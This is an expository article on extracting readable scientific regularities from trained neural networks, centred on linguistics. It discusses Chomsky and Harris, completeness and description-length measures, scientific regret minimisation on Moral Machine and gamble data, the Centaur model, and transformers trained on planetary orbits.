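# Using trained machine-learning models to discover structure in a scientific domain, with language as the main case

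## What it means to use a trained model to study its domain

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Scientists train such models to predict the shape of a protein, the illnesses a patient will develop or the next word of a sentence, and some of these models predict better than any theory people have written down. Such a model may have learned regularities that nobody has yet stated. Researchers in several sciences, including linguistics, are trying to extract these regularities in a form people can read and test.

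A model's *domain* is the part of the world its training data comes from, such as a language, proteins, or the orbits of the planets. A *structure* is a regularity in the domain that someone can state separately from the data and that predicts cases nobody has yet observed. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses states a structure, whereas a table of last year's planetary positions does not, however exact it is. To find structure using a trained model, people study the model to learn what it has absorbed. This differs from the work of AI systems that write up discoveries themselves, as in the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026.

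### How a network learns to predict

Most of the models in question are neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and puts out another list. Each layer consists of many small units, or nodes, and every node does the same kind of sum. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

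output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function can be as simple as "replace negative numbers by zero", but its graph must not be a straight line, because a stack of layers that only multiplied and added could do no more than a single layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are the network's *activations* at that layer. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends, so activations are the natural place to look for what the network has computed about a particular sentence or protein.

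Training sets a network's weights, which start out random. A language model, for example, is a network that takes a stretch of text in numerical form and outputs a probability for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. It works backwards through the layers to find how the penalty would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty. After many such steps, engineers test the network on text that they kept out of training, because a network can also do well on its training text by memorising it.

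The engineers choose the number of layers, the function f and the data, but nobody chooses the weights, of which a large network has hundreds of millions or more. The penalty does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities, so any arrangement of weights that lowers the penalty is acceptable.

### Prediction without explanation

Ptolemy predicted the motions of the planets with an Earth-centred model in which each planet moved on a circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moved along another circle. With enough epicycles one can approximate any path, so the model's accuracy was no evidence about how planets really move. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, report that critics make the same objection to neural networks, arguing that if a device can approximate anything, we learn nothing from its approximating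 language. Futrell and Mahowald think the objection is short-sighted because language models do learn real linguistic structure. But the evidence for this comes from experiments with the models, and the critics are right that good predictions alone would not have been enough to show it.

A network can also predict well for reasons that have little to do with the domain being studied. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Fingers and fish appeared together in the training photographs, so relying on fingers reduced the training loss. This is a sensible way to label such photographs, but it reveals nothing about fish.

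In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) distinguishes understanding how a model works from using the model to understand some part of the world. She starts with a simple example, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. By the time the coins stop moving, the board is segregated. The procedure is easy to follow, but for years nobody had evidence that preferences of this sort drive people's moves in real cities. Schelling had shown how segregation could arise, and only later surveys gave some limited support to the claim that it does arise this way. Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of empirical support for the connection between a model and its target.

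She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

- A network that classifies photographs of moles, and that by its makers' account does better than dermatologists, has a strong link to its target, because doctors already know that the look of a mole bears on whether it is cancerous.
- The "deep patient" network, which its makers trained on the records of some 700,000 patients to predict 78 illnesses, sits in the middle. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers guessed that the routine screening of so many patients had made the frequency of the tests uninformative, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
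- A third network, given two people's dating-site photographs, picked out the gay man in 91% of pairs and the lesbian in 83%. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. But many of the cues were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan concludes that the main obstacle to understanding is a weak link, not opacity. Her cases show that a weak link can spoil an explanation, but because all three networks are opaque, comparing them cannot show how much more we would understand if they were transparent. The two problems are also hard to separate, since someone who does not know which parts of a photograph affect a network's output can hardly judge whether those parts have anything to do with the disease. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*,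 challenges Sullivan's account on different grounds and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture how observed quantities vary together without deriving this from underlying causes.

Opacity hinders discovery in a way that it does not hinder clinical use. A doctor can use the mole classifier without knowing how it works, but a scientist who hopes to learn a new regularity from it has no hypothesis to test until somebody identifies one in the model. Even then, the regularity may not hold in the world.

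### The hope and the doubt

*Interpretability* is the study of what a trained network represents and computes. In their review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for some science, this suggests that it represents something about the world that people do not yet know. They ask what we might learn about protein folding from networks that predict protein structure, or about disease from a superhuman AI radiographer.

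The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what the "something" is. A system might beat human tools because it has learned a law that nobody has found, or because it stores an enormous number of small facts, none of much interest alone, and weighs them all at once.

At least one network has clearly learned something compact and surprising. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. People solve such sums by adding and then subtracting 12. The network in effect turned each number into a set of waves and combined them, a method from Fourier analysis that the researchers understood only in retrospect, as Sharkey and colleagues remark. The finding is encouraging, but it uncovered a method of calculation in a domain whose facts were already known.

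Other networks may not hold anything so tidy. A structure is *simple*, in the sense used here, if its statement and a list of its exceptions are together much shorter than the data it accounts for. The rule that English verbs form their past tense with "-ed" is simple in this sense, because the rule and a list of a couple of hundred irregular verbs cover many thousands of verbs. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares the interpretability of a model to its description length, roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line. A network with hundreds of millions of weights may have a short equivalent that nobody has noticed, or it may have none, in which case the shortest accurate account of what it learned is more or less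 the network itself.

The same physicists hold that a genuine discovery must meet two conditions. People must be able to follow how the model reaches its output, or they cannot check the claim. They must also be able to connect the output with what is already known in their field, or they have only numbers without context. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that no person can, but Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret. To explain its predictions, they cite the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together in space tend to have mutated together. AlphaFold's designers knew this and built it into the system, so the part of its success that people can explain rests on something they knew beforehand.

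### Language as the main case

Language suits this kind of inquiry because text is plentiful, native speakers can judge new sentences on the spot, and linguists have written detailed theories to compare with what a network has learned. The models are also very good at their task. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a network one hundredth the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, predicts the next token better than people do. By the inference above, it represents something about English text that people do not know. Much of that will not interest a grammarian, such as how often names recur or which topics are common in newspapers. But speakers also follow rules that they cannot state. Linguists have not finished describing these rules, and they disagree over whether the full set would be simple.

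A known rule of English grammar will serve as an example throughout. A present-tense verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject phrase, wherever that noun stands in the sentence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the main noun is "keys", so the verb is "are". Matching the verb to the nearest noun before it would wrongly give "is". Matching it to the first noun in the sentence works here, but would wrongly give "are" in "Behind the cabinets the key is rusting". Finding the main noun requires knowing how the words group into phrases.

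A grammar can state this briefly. *Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) uses rules that rewrite one symbol as a string of others. A sentence becomes a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A plural noun phrase becomes an article, a noun and a plural ending, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase. "The keys to the cabinet" is then a plural noun phrase, and "cabinet" does not affect its number. Another rule sets the verb's form according to the number of the noun phrase before it.

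Some models predict each word from only the few words just before it, by counting how often such sequences have occurred. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, such a model must count sequences of at least five words to choose between "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", because a shorter sequence leaves out "keys". A phrase like "the keys to the old oak cabinet" requires even longer sequences, and counting these quickly becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words already allows 10²⁵ possible sequences of five.

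### Harris's procedures and Chomsky's objection

The idea of deriving a grammar from text by a systematic method is older than neural networks. Zellig Harris set out the most thorough version in *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951). Its central notion is the *distribution* of an element, which Harris defines as all the environments in which the element occurs (excerpted in Buccellati's *Zellig Harris*, 2014). He admitted no other criterion. A linguist cuts recorded utterances into segments and groups segments into one phoneme, a basic sound unit of the language, if they never occur in the same environment. For instance, English speakers pronounce "p" with a puff of breath at the start of a word, as in "pin", but without one after "s", as in "spin", so the two sounds count as one phoneme. The linguist then looks for *morphemes*, the smallest units that carry meaning, and classifies them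 by their environments too.

Harris meant his procedures to make linguists' choices explicit, not to turn text into grammar automatically. In practice, he wrote, linguists take short cuts and make intuitive guesses, and two of them working on the same material may arrive at different elements. An obituary, *Zellig S. Harris*, also stresses that his formal procedures do not lead to a unique result, and remarks that the book made him famous "often for the wrong reasons". *A minimalist program for linguistics* finds in his writings a lifelong concern with meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he only sorted sequences. Harris also acknowledged that even a collection of text large enough to contain nearly every morpheme of a language will lack many of the environments in which each can occur, and that a morpheme may always appear in a new environment.

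Chomsky used this difficulty to argue against statistical models of grammar. Any English speaker can tell that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, though nonsensical, and that the same words in reverse order are not grammatical. In 1957 it was fair to assume that no part of either string had ever occurred in English conversation. Chomsky argued that any statistical model would therefore rule out both for the same reason, so being grammatical cannot be the same as being probable.

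Chomsky's second argument was against any device that produces a sentence from left to right while passing through a fixed, finite number of internal states, as the word-counting models do. English lets us put a sentence inside a sentence. Between "if" and "then" we can place an "either … or", and inside that "the man who said that … is arriving today". Each opening word must be matched by a later one, in reverse order. The grammar sets no limit on the number of unfinished pairs, but a device with finitely many states can keep track of only a limited number. Chomsky accepted that if we simply imposed a limit, a finite-state grammar would be possible, since in the worst case it could list the sentences. His objection is ultimately to the length of that description, because the grammar would be so complex as to be of little use.

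The premise of the case against statistics is true of a model that only counts the sequences it has seen. But a neural network computes a probability for any string, seen or unseen, and Futrell and Mahowald date the first signs of subject-verb agreement in such networks to 2016. The conclusion has held up better, because raw probability does not separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, even when the network that computes it has learned a good deal of grammar. Futrell and Mahowald report that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" only about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about sixty times as likely because its words are more common.

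Chomsky also thought that linguists like Harris were asking too much of a theory. A *discovery procedure* would construct the grammar mechanically from a body of text, a *decision procedure* would determine whether a proposed grammar was the best one, and an *evaluation procedure* would pick the better of two grammars. He advised linguists to settle for evaluation, and pointed out that few sciences have a mechanical way of doing even that. The better grammar is the one that agrees with speakers' judgments and keeps the whole system simplest, however the linguist arrived at it. Chomsky allowed for "intuition, guess-work, all sorts of partial methodological hints", and granted in a footnote that imperfect discovery procedures could supply useful hints. On his terms, a rule that somebody reads off the activations of a neural network would have the same standing as one that a linguist guessed.

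## Estimating how much structure is left to find

Working out what a trained network has learned is slow, so it helps to first measure how much better the network predicts than the best existing theory. If it does much better on the same cases, the theory is missing something, but if the two do equally well, the network has probably not learned any important regularity that the theory lacks. Error rates alone are hard to judge because some error is unavoidable. For example, English writers use both "is" and "are" after "the committee", and nobody can always predict which.

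### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that allows for this. The *completeness* of a theory is the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that it captures:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a crude guess, and the lowest achievable error is the best anyone could do with the same information. Suppose we want to predict whether the verb in a sentence is singular or plural. In this invented example, tossing a coin gives an error of 0.50, matching the verb to the nearest noun gives 0.20, and the best available network gives 0.10. The nearest-noun rule reduces the coin-toss error by 0.30 and the network reduces it by 0.40, so the rule is 75% complete.

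For some experiments, the lowest achievable error is easy to estimate. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, uses data in which many people answered the same questions. Its lookup table predicts, for each question, the average or most common answer that other people gave. With enough answers per question, no theory that works from the question alone can predict noticeably better than this table.

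| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sure payment people consider equal to a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| People's first move in an unfamiliar game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| The last of eight coin flips that people invent | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

The theory in the first row is cumulative prospect theory, which holds that people distort both sums of money and probabilities in regular ways. Nearly all of its seemingly large error comes from people valuing the same lottery differently. In the third row, participants typed series of heads and tails that were meant to look random. The theory that people avoid long runs barely improves on a guess of 50%, and even the lookup table does only slightly better. The theory captures about a seventh of what anyone could predict, as measured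 by the table.

Fudenberg and colleagues also tried a much smaller table for the coin flips, with eight rows, one for each possible number of heads among the first seven flips. It achieved 59% of the possible improvement, so a good part of what the theory missed was very simple.

A lookup table doesn't work for whole sentences because most of them occur only once. The best available network has to replace it, and someone may always build a better one. If a future network reached an error of 0.05 in the invented example, the completeness of the nearest-noun rule would fall from 75% to 67%. Completeness measured against a network can therefore make a theory look better than it is, but not worse.

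The figure also depends on the choice of test cases. The theory of first moves scored 97% on games where, against an opponent who plays at random, one move was far better than the others. Similarly, the nearest-noun rule would do well on ordinary prose, where the main noun is usually next to its verb, but badly on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table".

A flexible theory can also be nearly complete because it fits almost anything. To detect this, Fudenberg and Liang (2020) generated 2,000 random patterns of behaviour and fitted the theory to each in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*. The theory's *restrictiveness* is the average error that remained, as a fraction of the naive error. A version of cumulative prospect theory scored only 0.25, so it fits even random patterns fairly well, and its high completeness is weaker evidence than it seems. *Comparing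 the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) builds a similar correction into the measure itself by scoring a theory over a distribution of parameter settings instead of only at the best-fitting one. This lowers the score of a theory that allows many badly fitting settings.

### One missing rule or thousands of small ones

Completeness measures the gap between theory and network but doesn't identify what the theory is missing, which is sometimes a single rule. Fudenberg and Liang tried to predict the most common move in each of 86 games. They used a theory in which each player picks the move with the highest average payoff, assuming the opponent moves at random. They also trained a machine-learning model, a collection of decision trees, on the same task. In 14 of the games, the trees predicted the most common move correctly and the theory did not. When Fudenberg and Liang examined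 these games, they found that each had another move with almost as high an average payoff and less variation in payoff. Players tended to choose that safer move.

Fudenberg and Liang added one parameter to the theory, for risk aversion, and it then predicted at least as well as the trees. The new theory was also highly restrictive, at 0.91, so its success was not due merely to flexibility. But that success depended on those 86 games. When they used another algorithm to design games where the improved theory should fail, people did often depart from it. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of more than 2,400 games and found that a deep network predicted choices better than the leading theories.

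A gap of the same size might instead consist of thousands of unrelated facts. *Two-part description length* makes the difference precise by measuring the combined length of a rule and its list of exceptions in bits (yes-or-no answers). A rule is worth having if this total is shorter than a list of all the cases.

Take 10,000 verbs, each either regular or irregular. Recording this verb by verb takes one bit each, or 10,000 bits. Now suppose the rule says that verbs are regular, and a share p of them are exceptions. An efficient code for the exceptions needs, per verb,

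−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

With 200 exceptions, p is 0.02 and the formula gives about 0.1414. The list takes about 1,414 bits, or about seven bits per exception, and stating the rule takes some more. Irregular forms such as "went" have to be listed with or without the rule, so they cancel out. With 4,000 exceptions the list takes about 9,710 bits, so the rule saves bits only if it can be stated in fewer than 290. With 5,000 exceptions the list takes the full 10,000 bits, and the rule saves nothing.

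The same arithmetic applies to the gap between a theory and a network. A theory might fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 verbs while a network fails on only 100. Listing the theory's exceptions takes about 4,690 bits. If one further rule covers the 900 verbs that only the network gets right, the list shrinks to 100 exceptions and about 808 bits, so the rule saves nearly 3,900 bits, minus the bits needed to state it. But if the network has memorised those 900 verbs, a description must still list them one at a time and gets no shorter. The theory's completeness is the same in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a missing rule from a list of memorised verbs. To tell which accounts for a real gap, researchers can start by examining the cases where the theory's and the network's predictions differ.

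### Scientific regret minimisation

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Regret*, in machine learning, is the part of an error that a better choice would have avoided. The procedure directs attention to the avoidable errors of a theory:

1. Collect a large set of data and train an unconstrained network on it.
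2. Fit a simple, readable theory to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the theory's predictions differ most from the network's.
4. Look for something these cases have in common, state it as a new term in the theory, and fit the theory again.
5. Repeat until the theory predicts about as well as the network, then test the new terms in fresh experiments.

The unusual step is the third. Scientists normally compare a theory with the data, but in a large set of data the worst mismatches are often accidents. Write f for the true regularity, g for the theory's prediction and y for the observed value, which is f plus random noise of variance σ². Then, on average,

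(y − g)² = (f − g)² + σ²

The researcher wants to see f − g, the theory's real error, but noise obscures it, and the largest chance deviation grows with the number of cases. Replacing y with the network's prediction removes this noise but introduces the network's own errors. This helps once those errors add less than σ², which a network with enough training data will achieve. Because f is unknown, Agrawal and colleagues took the network's better predictions than the theory's as a sign that its errors were small enough. The method misses any mistake that the network shares with the theory, because their predictions then agree.

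They tried it on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. They used about 15 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their starting theory gave a value to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It then subtracted a penalty if saving a side meant swerving and another if that side was crossing illegally. The theory had 22 adjustable numbers, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

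The worst mismatch between theory and data was a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people made that choice, and both the theory and the network predicted a figure in that range for this one. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a result among 649 people, so a fault in the data is more likely. Either way, there was no moral principle to discover in this mismatch.

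The worst mismatches between theory and network were more useful. They involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 70% of people would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. Together, the theory's two penalties had outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers therefore added a rule that humans come before animals, and soon another that favours the young over the old. The designers of the Moral Machine had built both contrasts into it, along with four others, so this round mostly recovered what they had put in. Later rounds found effects that nobody had planned.

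Over four rounds, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's. If we take a coin toss as the naive baseline, the starting theory was already about 96% complete relative to the network, and the method supplied only the remaining 4% or so. This gain came from several additions rather than a single missing rule. The six built-in contrasts raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and three more rounds of finer contrasts and combinations of conditions added the other 0.8.

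Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the effects on new participants, having registered their predictions beforehand.

- People were less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was a dog. The difference was between 11% and 28%, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- People penalised a group for crossing illegally less if it consisted only of children than if it also included an adult. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted appeared, as did seven of the eight cases in which they predicted none.
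- When there was no crossing signal, people treated someone they valued less, such as a man rather than a woman, almost as if that person were crossing illegally, provided the car was already heading that way. All eight predictions held.

These experiments are the best evidence for the method because they tested regularities in people's judgments without relying on the network. But the participants were still judging the same kind of cartoon dilemma.

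### Choosing between gambles

The same group applied machine learning to human decision-making, a subject with a much longer theoretical history. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier set. Each problem offered two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities.

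The researchers trained a series of networks under fewer and fewer constraints. In expected utility theory, people give each payoff a subjective value, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. A network that kept this formula but learned the curve that turns money into subjective value agreed with the majority's choice in 81.41% of problems. A network that also learned a curve for subjective probability, as in prospect theory, reached 82.33%. A network with no such constraints, whose valuation of one gamble could depend on the other, reached 84.81%.

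The last step, which let each gamble affect the value of the other, brought the largest improvement. The classic theories value each gamble separately, so better curves for money and probability could not have closed the gap. In a second round of constrained networks, letting the value of a payoff depend on all the payoffs in both gambles mattered most.

To turn this into a theory, Peterson and colleagues looked at the problems where classic theory and the unconstrained network disagreed most. In some of them, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others set likely losses against high uncertainty. They guessed that people use different strategies for different problems, and built a model that mixes two value curves and two probability curves. One value curve treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is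 a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities. The mixture reached 84.15%, close to the unconstrained network's score, and needed less data.

All four curves are easy to read and resemble ones that economists and psychologists had proposed. But two neural networks set the mixture for each problem, so part of the theory is still opaque. The researchers did find that the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predict which value curve applies.

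With as little data as earlier studies had, the networks predicted less well than theories devised by people. They did better only when given more data. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple, and they expect future theories to be more complex. On this evidence, we can recognise parts of what makes a network predict better than a theory even if the whole can't be written as a formula as short as that theory.

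### Centaur

Scientific regret minimisation normally needs a large dataset for each question, which most psychologists do not have. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by training a single model, Centaur, on many experiments. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into ordinary English, covering some 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts. Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out of training better than existing psychological models in every comparison but one. Its average loss per response, measured as the negative log probability used to train language models, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the psychological models.

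As a demonstration, Binz and colleagues used data from an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products after seeing four experts' positive or negative ratings of each. Some experts were more reliable than others. The team first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

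This strategy fitted the choices better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The criterion combines misfit with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower scores are better. The researchers then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the greatest advantage. In all ten, the participant had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was endorsed by a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the either-or strategy with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the better experts, which lowered the score to 71.7.

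The new formula clearly predicts better, but the team's interpretation is less secure. They conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than weighing all the ratings by reliability. But the counting rule gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the other rule gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so any average of the two is another set of declining weights. If the rules count equally, for example, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The new formula therefore also weighs all the ratings, with one adjustable number where the original study's version had fixed weights, so its good fit cannot show which description is true of people's thinking.

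Critics make a more general form of this complaint about Centaur itself. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, on the site Kritik Bakis, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond within a millisecond.

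These objections count heavily against treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less against using it to find a theory's avoidable errors, which requires only that it predict people's choices well in the experiment at hand. The researchers could check this in the product study because they had the participants' actual choices and Centaur had trained on other people in the same experiment. When Centaur and a theory disagree about an unfamiliar kind of experiment, the mistake might just as well be Centaur's, and only new data from people could show which is wrong.

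## Training a model that could contain the structure

A network can predict better than every existing theory and still not contain the structure a scientist hopes to find, because many rules fit any finite set of data. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles, but with 14 if the gaps grow by two. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than another that fits the data equally well. Engineers shape a network's inductive bias by choosing its architecture, the form and variety of its training data, and the objective (the penalty that training reduces).

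A network trained only on planetary positions might learn Kepler's ellipses, Newton's laws, or neither. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next month, but Newton's laws also give the force on the planet and apply to tides and falling apples.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried to find out which. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. The *transformer* is the design behind most language models. At each token, it can use all the earlier tokens in the *context*, the input that the network receives at once.

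When predicting one step ahead on new solar systems, the transformer had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised the *inductive bias probe*. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. Together they make up the *state* of the system. Two planets at the same point but moving at different speeds are in different states. If a network has learned the theory, it should rely on the state when it learns something new from a few examples. The probe works as follows:

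1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of the masses, positions and velocities.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network, which means training it further, on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat with 100 invented quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. For many pairs of orbits, measure how far apart the predictions are on average.
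6. Do the same for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state as input, and compare.

For two orbits x and x′, the measure in the fifth step is

distance(x, x′) = average over all copies of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)²

The probe checks whether orbits that are close together for the oracle are also close together for the network. It doesn't score accuracy, because a few examples don't determine the invented quantity's value elsewhere. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

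Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits given numbers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was close to Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers replaced the network with an oracle that averaged the forces of the two most similar known states, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

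They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network fails to apply Newton's law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the formulas may differ between samples only because no short formula describes the network's errors.

The comparison with the oracle also needs some care, because the oracle received the planet's mass directly. The network could hardly work it out from positions, since a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within an orbit. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with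 distance but is still wrong.

Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn mainly what they need to know about the board to predict the next move. Networks trained on records of games almost always propose legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got some pieces wrong, and the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. Training on games still helped when transformers were fine-tuned to judge which colour had more pieces. A transformer that had trained on games was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one that had not.

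### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the best weighted sum of these numbers in Vafa's trained network recovered the true coordinate with an R² of 0.86, where 1 means a perfect match. A network with such a distorted map of space cannot compute distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on distance.

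They therefore removed the bins and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Adding random noise to the input positions during training made the network better at correcting such errors. It then predicted better than a network with bins, whatever the amount of training data.

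This network had learned about ellipses. To make it compute forces precisely, Liu and colleagues had to shorten its context from 100 positions to two. The reason follows from how a planet moves over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions supply every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration from the planet's position relative to the sun, whereas a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

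Liu and colleagues checked this with *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's activations fitted to a chosen quantity. The inductive bias probe, despite its name, does not use activations. With a context of two, the linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the measurements of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a context of 100, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

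A transformer can learn to compute forces, but one that predicts well may not have done so. The network with the longer context fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked it over the network that computed forces. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. In an unfamiliar domain, researchers would have to train networks under several restrictions and compare what each one learned. They would also need a way to recognise new quantities, since a linear probe can detect only those that somebody has already named.

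The experiment was also easier than Vafa's because all its suns have the same mass, whereas those in Vafa's data vary tenfold. If the sun's mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to determine the acceleration. Liu and colleagues also read the force from the network's activations instead of fine-tuning it on new tasks, so their results don't show whether it would pass Vafa's test.

Kepler's ellipse is itself a structure, though, and extracting it from a network in 1600 would have been a major discovery, so the Keplerian network was not a failure at discovery.

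### The preference for simple functions

Nobody knows the linguistic equivalent of Newton's equation, so linguists cannot choose a network's restrictions by working back from the answer. They rely more on the biases that networks already have. Futrell and Mahowald describe how a network's error on new data falls as the network grows, rises as it becomes able to memorise its training data, and falls again as it grows larger still. The second fall contradicts statisticians' earlier expectation that a network large enough to memorise its training data would do so and fail on new cases.

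The usual explanation for why large networks generalise well is that they have a soft preference for simple functions. They can represent very irregular functions, but training tends to lead to simpler ones. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have instead looked for hard limits on what can be learned. On their account, children can acquire only certain kinds of grammar, which explains both how they learn from so little and why languages resemble each other. Futrell and Mahowald argue that the success of large networks removes one reason for believing in such limits, because good generalisation doesn't require them. Children may still have such limits.

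In this context, "simple" means that small changes to the input rarely change the output, not that the rule is short to state. For example, a rule that accepts strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones is short, but changing any digit reverses the answer. Transformers are biased against functions this *sensitive*. A transformer can compute them, but only with weights so finely balanced that a slight change produces a different function, so training is unlikely to find them. Human languages rarely contain such rules either. Repeated negation is an exception, and few people can say at once whether someone who is "not not not not wearing a tie" is wearing one. The shared bias helps transformers learn language, but a transformer might miss a short rule of this kind in another domain.

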